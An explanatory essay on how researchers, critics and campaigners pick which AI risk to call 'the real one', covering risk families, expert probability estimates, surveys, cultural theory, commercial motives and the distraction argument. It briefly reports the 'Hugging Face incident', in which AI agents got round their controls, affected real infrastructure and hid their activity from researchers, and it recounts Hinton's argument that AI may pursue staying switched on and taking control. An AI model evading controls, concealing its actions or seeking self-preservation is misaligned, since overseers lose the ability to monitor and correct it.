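# How people choose which AI risk to call the real one, and why it matters

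## What does it mean to call one AI risk the real one?

AI risk means the harm that artificial intelligence systems do now or could do later. It includes harms as different as biased hiring software, forged videos of politicians, mass layoffs and engineered pandemics. Researchers, officials, company heads and campaigners disagree about how large each danger is. Some also make a single-danger claim, asserting that one AI risk is the real one and that the others deserve little or no attention.

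Two articles published in the same week of September 2026 come close to calling one AI risk the real one. Both turn away from extinction, but toward different risks. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that nobody needs to wait for a possible catastrophe because AI is already wreaking havoc. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) responds to a series of extinction warnings from AI researchers and worries more about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

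### The main families of AI risk

There is no agreed list of AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by more than 100 experts, uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, uses five. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 risks. Most public argument, though, is about five families of risk.

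Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and lost work. Some of this damage happens without anyone intending it. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but once they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI.

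Misuse is harm that people do using AI, as opposed to harm from AI acting against its operators' wishes. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns in which attackers imitate the voices of senior US officials with AI to win targets' trust, then go after their accounts, sensitive information or money. A more feared misuse is making weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

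Loss of control is the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. By late August there was a small-scale example, though still far from the full scenario. OpenAI published an account of a model that had got round its controls and affected real infrastructure, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, named in reference to a company that hosts AI models.

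Economic disruption is mostly about jobs. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment in those industries rose over the same period among people in their fifties. However, the bank's researchers could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, a caveat that the World Internet Conference gives only in a footnote.

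Concentration of power differs from the other risks because it may happen even when AI systems do exactly what their operators intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that, even then, surveillance, prediction and persuasion by AI can strengthen whoever controls the systems. The usual example is a coup, which has traditionally needed many conspirators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that a small group with highly advanced AI could manage without them. Concentration of power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

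Extinction is not one of these families because it is a degree of severity, which risks in more than one family could reach. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could lead to such a disaster. In one, AI systems pursue goals that clash with human interests and people cannot stop them. In the other, people cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. A speaker who says "extinction is the real risk" may mean either, and the two require different precautions.

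The families also overlap because they are defined by different things. "Present" describes when a harm happens, "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it comes about, and the other two describe what it does to society. For example, a deepfake video that falsely claimed the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn before Ireland's 2025 presidential election was both a present harm and misuse. In the 24-risk exercise, the researchers acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings. This matters when choosing one risk as the real one, because a danger can rank higher just by being defined broadly.

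### How the dispute became public in 2023

Academics were arguing over which AI risk was the real one well before most people had heard of the dispute. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) described two hostile camps among researchers on AI and society. One camp thought worries about advanced AI were overblown, while some in the other thought those worries mattered far more than anything else. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2016 article in which the researcher Kate Crawford had already called speculation about future AI a distraction from "very real problems".

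ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 brought the quarrel to a mass audience. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

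The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which they said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might help. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they also called it crucial to address the harm people already feel, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks. So the organisers were not claiming that extinction was the only AI danger, but a reader could understandably think they were, because the statement named no other.

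In June the editors of *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. They argued in part that attention to one risk reduces what people do about a more deserving one (the distraction argument).

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) objected in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the worries of leading AI scientists so confidently, and that wrongly dismissing them would do far more harm than a false alarm. Price also asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, likewise note that the "existential" and "immediate" narratives compete in public debate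 although people don't have to choose between them.

### Three things "real" can mean

The editors' phrase "actual risks", like "real", can mean that a harm has been documented, that it is the largest, or that it should get priority when people allocate effort. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a harm is on record, a speaker needs documented cases. There are many for fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks, while the evidence for dangers that depend on future systems comes from laboratory tests, modelling and theory. But the number of recorded cases is a poor measure of how large a harm is. The OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards in the news rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and that count depends on press habits as well as on harm. Slow damage, to schooling for example, produces few incidents that can be dated. Some harms would leave a record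 only once it was too late to use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench useless measures, while officials who wait for proof may leave people exposed.

In principle, the expected size of a harm is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. A harm certain to kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000, even though almost certainly nobody would die. Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" rests on this reasoning. It means that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten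 our species.

A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone with a lurid enough story can veto anything. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That seems a fair reason to take extinction seriously, but not to rank it above every other danger. Ranking it first also requires a figure for each rival danger on a common scale, and a common scale is hard to define. The 24-risk exercise defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Its researchers concede that these may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

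Which risk deserves effort first depends on its size, how soon the harm will arrive, and whether anyone can do anything about it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the remark as doubt that people can do productive work on the problem yet, which is compatible with the problem being enormous. They also describe a dispute in which the two sides argued past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superintelligence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not rely on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreement was really about how important and tractable the work was at the time.

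A speaker can slide between these meanings in three sentences. Here is an invented one:

> Criminals are already cloning officials' voices to steal money. So fraud is the real AI risk. So the people who study runaway AI should drop it and work on fraud.

The first sentence describes what is on record, and it is true. The second adds nothing if "real" means "on record", but a listener will probably take it to mean "largest", and the speaker has not compared the sizes of the risks. The third is about where effort should go. To support it, the speaker would need to know how much fraud the extra people would prevent and how much danger would result from their leaving their old work.

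Someone worried about extinction can just as easily make the same mistake, arguing that extinction would be worse than any fraud, so it is the real risk and money spent on preventing fraud is wasted. This person considers how bad extinction would be but not how likely it is, and the conclusion about money is equally unsupported.

People seldom call one AI risk "the real one" outright in print. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, came fairly close when they wrote that the present risks of AI are "real and here now" and urged readers to focus on today's problems. They also gave a reason, since they regarded the talk of future dangers as science fiction presented as science. Readers can dispute that reason because it is a claim about probability, but the word "real" alone gives them nothing to dispute.

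### Ranking risks, remedies and messages

Even someone who distinguishes the different meanings of "the real risk" may be ranking the wrong thing. Risk ranking orders dangers by size, urgency or how much effort they deserve. An official with a budget also needs to rank remedies, and a campaigner with one minute of airtime needs to rank messages. The top-ranked risk may not be the one that the top-ranked remedy or message addresses.

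The useful way to compare remedies is by marginal return, the harm that the next unit of effort prevents. Suppose one risk has an expected toll of 10,000 lives, and another million dollars would reduce that toll by 0.01%, saving one life. A second risk has an expected toll of 500 lives, and the same million would reduce it by 2%, saving ten. Spending on the second risk therefore ranks higher as a remedy, even though the first risk is larger.

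*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence that the ranking of AI risks depends on what people assume about precautions. Experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, then assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, competition between AI developers was among the five most severe risks and environmental harm was not. Under the second, the experts gave competition a 7% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030 and environmental harm a 12% chance. These ratings do not rank remedies, because the researchers did not ask which precautions work. They note that a moderate risk with an easy fix may call for a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody can reduce.

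Some remedies address more than one risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Safeguards inside a general-purpose model can hinder hackers, propagandists and weapon-makers at once. Incident reporting may also help with several risks, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for it.

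Campaigners fit their messages to their audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the opinion-research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups that summer and found that one sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women: current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then emerging ones such as the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophe. Neither test measured how large the dangers are. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the largest risk could sensibly open with jobs, though listeners may then think jobs are the campaigner's main worry.

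### Why the choice matters

People in charge of attention, money and law have only so much of each to give, and they use rankings of risk to divide it. Price notes that by late 2023 the topic of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and that in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, said in 2016 that, all else equal, it was more interested in AI developments that "would affect more people and more deeply", a preference based on the size of the effect. The link between ranking and action is tightest in law. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk and attaches different duties to each level, so a use's level determines what a company has to do about it.

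## Which danger do different groups call the real one, and why do they differ?

Few people who put one AI danger first deny that the others exist. They disagree about which should take priority. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three groups: people who warn of an AI apocalypse, "accelerationists" who want the technology built fast, and critical scholars who study the harms of existing systems. At least three other positions have prominent defenders.

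### The positions and their holders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold the starkest version of the view that extinction is the main danger. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Lawfare quotes the book's claim that if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls job loss and bioterrorism real issues, but argues that measures against them would not stop companies from building superintelligence. He thinks it is a mistake to open with familiar problems such as jobs, because listeners notice when people dwell on a problem they privately consider secondary, and because there may not be enough years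 left to lead the public gradually to the main one.

Geoffrey Hinton is less certain of disaster but worries about a similar mechanism. In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. The smart one worries Hinton too, because an AI can adopt subgoals (intermediate aims that help it reach the goal it was given), and staying switched on and taking control would help with almost any goal. A malicious ruler could also give an AI a terrible goal, but Hinton thinks AI could be dangerous even without one. Soares, who fears the same outcome, wants the race to superintelligence stopped, whereas Hinton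 wants independent evaluators to test models and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the extinction claims are overblown. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that company heads advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are, and that they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. The phrase "the real existential risk" is the headline writer's. On a podcast a month later, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power, and Gebru described how data centres harm the environment. Much of Gebru's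 complaint is about who holds power, though people usually place Gebru in the present-harms camp.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, go further in rejecting the terms of the debate. They told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that AI "boosters" and "doomers" are two sides of the same coin. They think both groups assume that immensely powerful AI is coming, and they want people to question that. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, the notes to Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026) called it a further stage in his "descent into doomerism". Sanders is also a prominent critic of large corporations, so opposition to the companies does not by itself determine which AI danger a person puts first.

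Like Franzen, others think the danger comes from the people who use or own AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, put mass surveillance, manipulation and military misuse ahead of extinction. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe people out, but point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. That would give it a reason to keep people alive until the whole supply chain ran without them. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, focuses less on the odds of extinction and asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future, whatever those odds are.

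Accelerationists call restraint the real danger. They describe AI as a leap for civilisation and think that regulating it now would slow innovation and give rival countries an advantage.

Another group regards AI as an ordinary technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly however fast the tools improve. They also doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can still filter out the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms, including ones that nobody foresaw.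 They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make any single failure worse.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that AI systems are tools without purposes of their own. It does not dismiss the extinction scenario, since a very capable tool could do terrible things if its developers specified the task badly. But it advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms because, it claims, there was "not a shred of evidence" in July 2025 that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That claim is out of date. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described huge advances in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research.

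Finally, some people try not to choose. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that investigates automated systems. They say that it takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and they reject superintelligence as the sole focus. Yet they conclude that attention belongs on parliaments, workplaces, rights and the power of companies, which is closer to a present-harms position than to neutrality. They argue that present work also protects the future, because human rights violations can weaken democracy, a weakened democracy is worse at coordinating, and a society that cannot coordinate may fail to deal with an existential threat. They concede that this argument needs empirical research.

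In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) come closer to refusing to call one danger the real one. They describe the stereotypes of an "Ethics" camp that cares about present social harms and an "Alignment" camp that cares about runaway AI, then point out that both camps want stronger rules for AI companies and worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable developers.

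### Do they expect different things to happen?

The simplest explanation for these differences is that people disagree about what is likely, and their estimates do vary. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards it as effectively zero. Axios reports several estimates in between. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

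The expected harm from extinction rises with its probability, so differences this large in the estimates could lead one person to rank extinction first among AI risks and another with the same values to rank it last.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out what explains such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". (Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that beats the best human scientists at research.) Each person then read one of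 four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the statements again.

Experts' answers tended to fall into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many people did not fit either cluster. For example, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

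Whether people see AI as a tool or an agent helps explain how they rank its risks, as well as the probabilities they give. People who see it as a tool naturally look for the danger in whoever uses it. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another complained that American restrictions were letting enemy nations get ahead.

Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew at least fairly well what "instrumental convergence" is, the idea in Hinton's example that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

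This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the survey, so they would be both well read on the subject and worried about it. The four passages changed opinions only slightly, but a few minutes' reading is unlikely to do much more.

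In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) had three language models extract guests' opinions about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme popular with AI researchers. The models broke each opinion into the chain of premises supporting it, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared optimists' and pessimists' chains on the same topic to find the root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two chains.

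LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to improve with it, so that a personal AI assistant will one day block another AI's attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that extinction leaves no second chance. Their disagreement comes mostly from different views of how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

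This pattern held across the debate on extinction. About 40% of the root disagreements were over causal beliefs, about 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts and 11% over values. On jobs, almost half were over forecasts, typically about whether new work will replace the old as it has after earlier inventions. On AI companions, by contrast, about a third were over values, for instance whether relief from loneliness counts for as much when it comes from a machine. But that topic had only a few dozen conclusions on each side, so the higher share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

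So people who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction seem to disagree mainly about how the world works. An earlier project reached the same conclusion after months of structured discussion between opposing experts, which gave hidden values plenty of time to surface. Koçak and colleagues' study has limits, though. One host chose all the guests, and the human check covered only the first step, in which the models extracted the arguments. In that check, two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains.

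The more serious limit is that the study pairs optimists with pessimists about the same risk, so it was not designed to capture disagreements about which danger to put first. Someone who says that extinction is possible but that discrimination by police software deserves the money first is not an optimist about extinction, yet still disagrees with someone like Soares about priorities. The study shows why people disagree about how big one danger is, which is a large part, but not all, of why they rank dangers differently.

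### Whose suffering counts, and when?

One way to tell whether someone's ranking of AI risks rests on probabilities or on values is to ask what would change it. Richards and colleagues list "checkpoints" that would make extinction more credible, such as AI control of weapons of mass destruction or a fully automated economy, from mining to chip-making. Their ranking should change if the world passes these checkpoints.

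Müller and Spielkamp's objections are more fundamental. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that once a calculation includes a virtually unlimited number of future people, even a 1% chance of affecting them all outweighs any harm only to people alive now. They hold that human dignity and rights are not quantities that a large enough number can override. On this view, better estimates of the probability of extinction would not settle the matter, because the mistake is to decide by multiplying probabilities by numbers of people.

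That is a good objection to some arguments for putting extinction first, but many of them do not depend on future generations. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, it is an enormous danger even if we count only people already born. How much future people count is decisive only when the probability is small. People who think in terms of rights also have a reason to care about a disaster that could kill everybody, because people have a right to life.

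People also differ over how certain a harm has to be before it counts. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the probability of AI catastrophe, unlike that of a coin landing heads, can't be based on repeated observations, so surveys of experts collect opinions. This is a reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, which an official does in practice by spending nothing on the danger.

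The third difference is about whose suffering matters most. Bristow and colleagues think the two stereotyped camps do reflect a moral difference. Work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, is mostly utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. Work on present harms tends to be egalitarian or prioritarian, giving extra weight to people who are already worse off. The two approaches give different answers when one danger threatens everybody a little and another falls heavily on a minority. Some critics add that wealthy people fear extinction because it is the one AI harm that would certainly reach them. But extinction would kill poor people too, so concern for the worst off does not make it unimportant. That concern does raise the priority of discrimination and badly paid work compared with harms of the same size to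 people who are better off.

### Loyalty to a group

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a different explanation. They argued that nobody can worry about every danger, so each community selects the ones that fit its way of life. For example, the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, suffered from many tropical diseases. But Douglas and Wildavsky reported that the Lele concentrated on lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on wrongdoing. Worrying about these dangers gave the Lele a way to enforce their rules and decide who was at fault.

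The book was mainly about the American environmental movement. Douglas and Wildavsky contrasted big government and big business, at the centre of society, with voluntary groups on its border. They argued that a voluntary group, which can't force its members to stay, keeps them by stressing that they are all equal and that a corrupt outside world threatens them. Invisible and irreversible pollution by greedy corporations is an ideal danger for such a group to choose. Later writers developed this into a theory with four outlooks. Hierarchists trust official experts to manage danger, individualists fear interference with markets, egalitarians fear the harm that powerful organisations do, and fatalists think they can't influence events.

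Parts of the AI dispute fit the theory well. Accelerationists fear regulation, as the theory predicts individualists will, and the critics of technology companies sound like egalitarians. Bristow and colleagues describe the study of present harms and the study of alignment as separate cultures that have seldom worked together. The first grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the sociology of science. Alignment has its roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, but many people now in the field belong to a close community whose shared purpose is to prevent existential catastrophe. Critics accuse that community of recruiting from a few elite universities and a narrow slice of society. A new researcher in either camp picks up friends, reading lists and a sense of what matters at the same time.

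The extinction-first camp is harder to classify under Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. It resembles their border groups in being a close-knit community that predicts catastrophe. But some of its members have senior jobs at the companies building AI, while others want those companies stopped. The theory could explain either position after the fact, which is a reason to be wary of it.

Critics of the theory have several other objections:

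- It can be circular. If an observer works out a group's way of life partly from the dangers it fears, the way of life cannot then explain the fears.
- It explains a belief by its usefulness to the group. That leaves out how individuals come to hold the belief, since nobody starts to fear pollution in order to keep a club together.
- It predicts poorly. When researchers measured people's outlooks with questionnaires, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the answers typically accounted for a tenth or less of the variation in how risky people thought things were.
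- Douglas and Wildavsky examined the motives of environmentalists much more sceptically than those of industry, although some of the pollution that environmentalists feared was doing serious damage.

Douglas and Wildavsky's claim was about why people pick some real dangers over others, and it leaves open which choice is wise.

Koçak and colleagues say that explanations based on worldviews would not have predicted their results, because the podcast guests disagreed so little about values. They also say that they studied where arguments diverge, not how people came to hold their opinions, so group loyalty may still play a part. People who trust markets may expect lost jobs to come back because of that trust, but the transcript would show only a disagreement over a forecast. Political parties may influence the public's views in a similar way. We can't tell how much loyalty matters, because neither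 study followed people as they joined or left a camp. A study that did could show whether people made friends in a camp before or after they adopted its forecasts.

### Who gains from the warnings?

The most common explanation in the press is money. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich.

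This charge has several versions. The first is that a warning works as an advertisement, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The second is that it helps companies win the rules they want, which is what Gebru means by "regulatory capture". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that alarm gives companies a justification for further investment, and gives industry insiders more authority than the public over what to do. Müller and Spielkamp make the most precise version, arguing that a future danger costs companies nothing now. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits won't matter to anyone. A claim for discrimination or copyright infringement, by contrast, would cost them money this year.

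Critics can help to sell a product too. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and also feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of "emotion AI", software that companies claim can read people's feelings. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on the fear that such software would manipulate people's emotions on a mass scale, which assumes that it works. Campaigners shifted the debate to the harm the software does when it doesn't work, for example when employers use it in hiring.

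The criti-hype objection depends on the claim that the technology is overrated. It is convincing about emotion AI, but less convincing about the most advanced systems since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Ma reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in that incident and hid what they were doing from researchers. Gebru could be right that the products are faulty without the warnings being hype, because a system can be both unreliable and dangerous.

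There is also evidence that extinction talk does not serve the companies very well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that some people took Hubinger's post for a disastrous blunder and others for calculated marketing. Company interest explains little if it fits a blunder as easily as a sales pitch. The warnings also hurt the companies' interests. Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would be a strange goal for an advertising campaign.

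Swoboda and colleagues question whether the warnings cause the effects that critics describe. They think technology executives dominate AI policy debates because the executives were already rich and powerful. Companies in many industries ask to regulate themselves, with or without warnings of catastrophe. They argue that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulation now. Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* is very hostile to the AI companies, yet concludes that they are acting against their market interest, probably because of an ideology. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) offers a weaker defence. It notes that Elon Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial, two years before a critic accused him of using warnings to win the AI race. The donation does not rule out mixed motives, particularly since Musk went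 on to build AI.

In Field's survey, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If extinction talk came mainly from the industry, its own engineers would be unlikely to find it the most exaggerated. But the survey can't settle much, because it had fewer than 20 respondents from industry. Engineers also don't write the advertisements, and executives may behave differently.

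People can make the same sort of charge against those who play down extinction. Brookings discloses that Meta, which builds AI, is an unrestricted donor, though it says that donations do not influence its authors. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* has a Google vice president among its co-authors. A company facing expensive safety rules has an obvious reason to want officials to think about something else. Academic critics also have interests. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarizes a 2024 essay by Vinsel and reports the complaint that scholars who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable new inventions that hardly anyone uses yet rather than the technologies hurting people now. Bristow and colleagues record that some people in the Alignment camp have dismissed their critics' concerns as a quarrel over status.

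None of these motives shows that a claim is false. A drug company wants its drug to work and will profit if people believe that it does. That is a good reason to demand an independent trial, but it isn't evidence of how the trial will turn out. The same applies to Amodei's 25% and to a Google executive's assurance that extinction is extremely unlikely. If the speaker's word is the only evidence, a motive is a reason to give it less weight, but the motive matters much less if the speaker offers an argument that others can check.

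Motives may explain which claims spread better than they explain why people believe them. A company can sincerely hold several beliefs and spend its publicity budget on the one that helps its business. Hinton's case separates the two questions fairly well. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hinton, who no longer works for Google, was pleased to see Anthropic warning about its own technology. Anthropic may have commercial reasons for those warnings, but such reasons would not affect the strength of Hinton's argument about subgoals.

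## Is it a good argument that one AI risk distracts from another?

Many critics say that extinction warnings do damage, whatever the motives behind them, because they draw effort away from the harm AI does now. The objection is still popular. Ball (2026) made it in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already causing harm and that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

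### The argument, premise by premise

Most people who make the distraction argument do so in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues put together a fuller version from press reports, a blog post and the *Nature* editorial of 2023, without claiming that any one critic holds all of it. It goes like this:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
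   - It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. For each possible effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they are not entirely neutral, but readers can check their reasons.

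Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused this. They think ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made people worry. They also point out that many warnings, such as those about people using AI to make biological weapons, don't make it sound all-powerful, and that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

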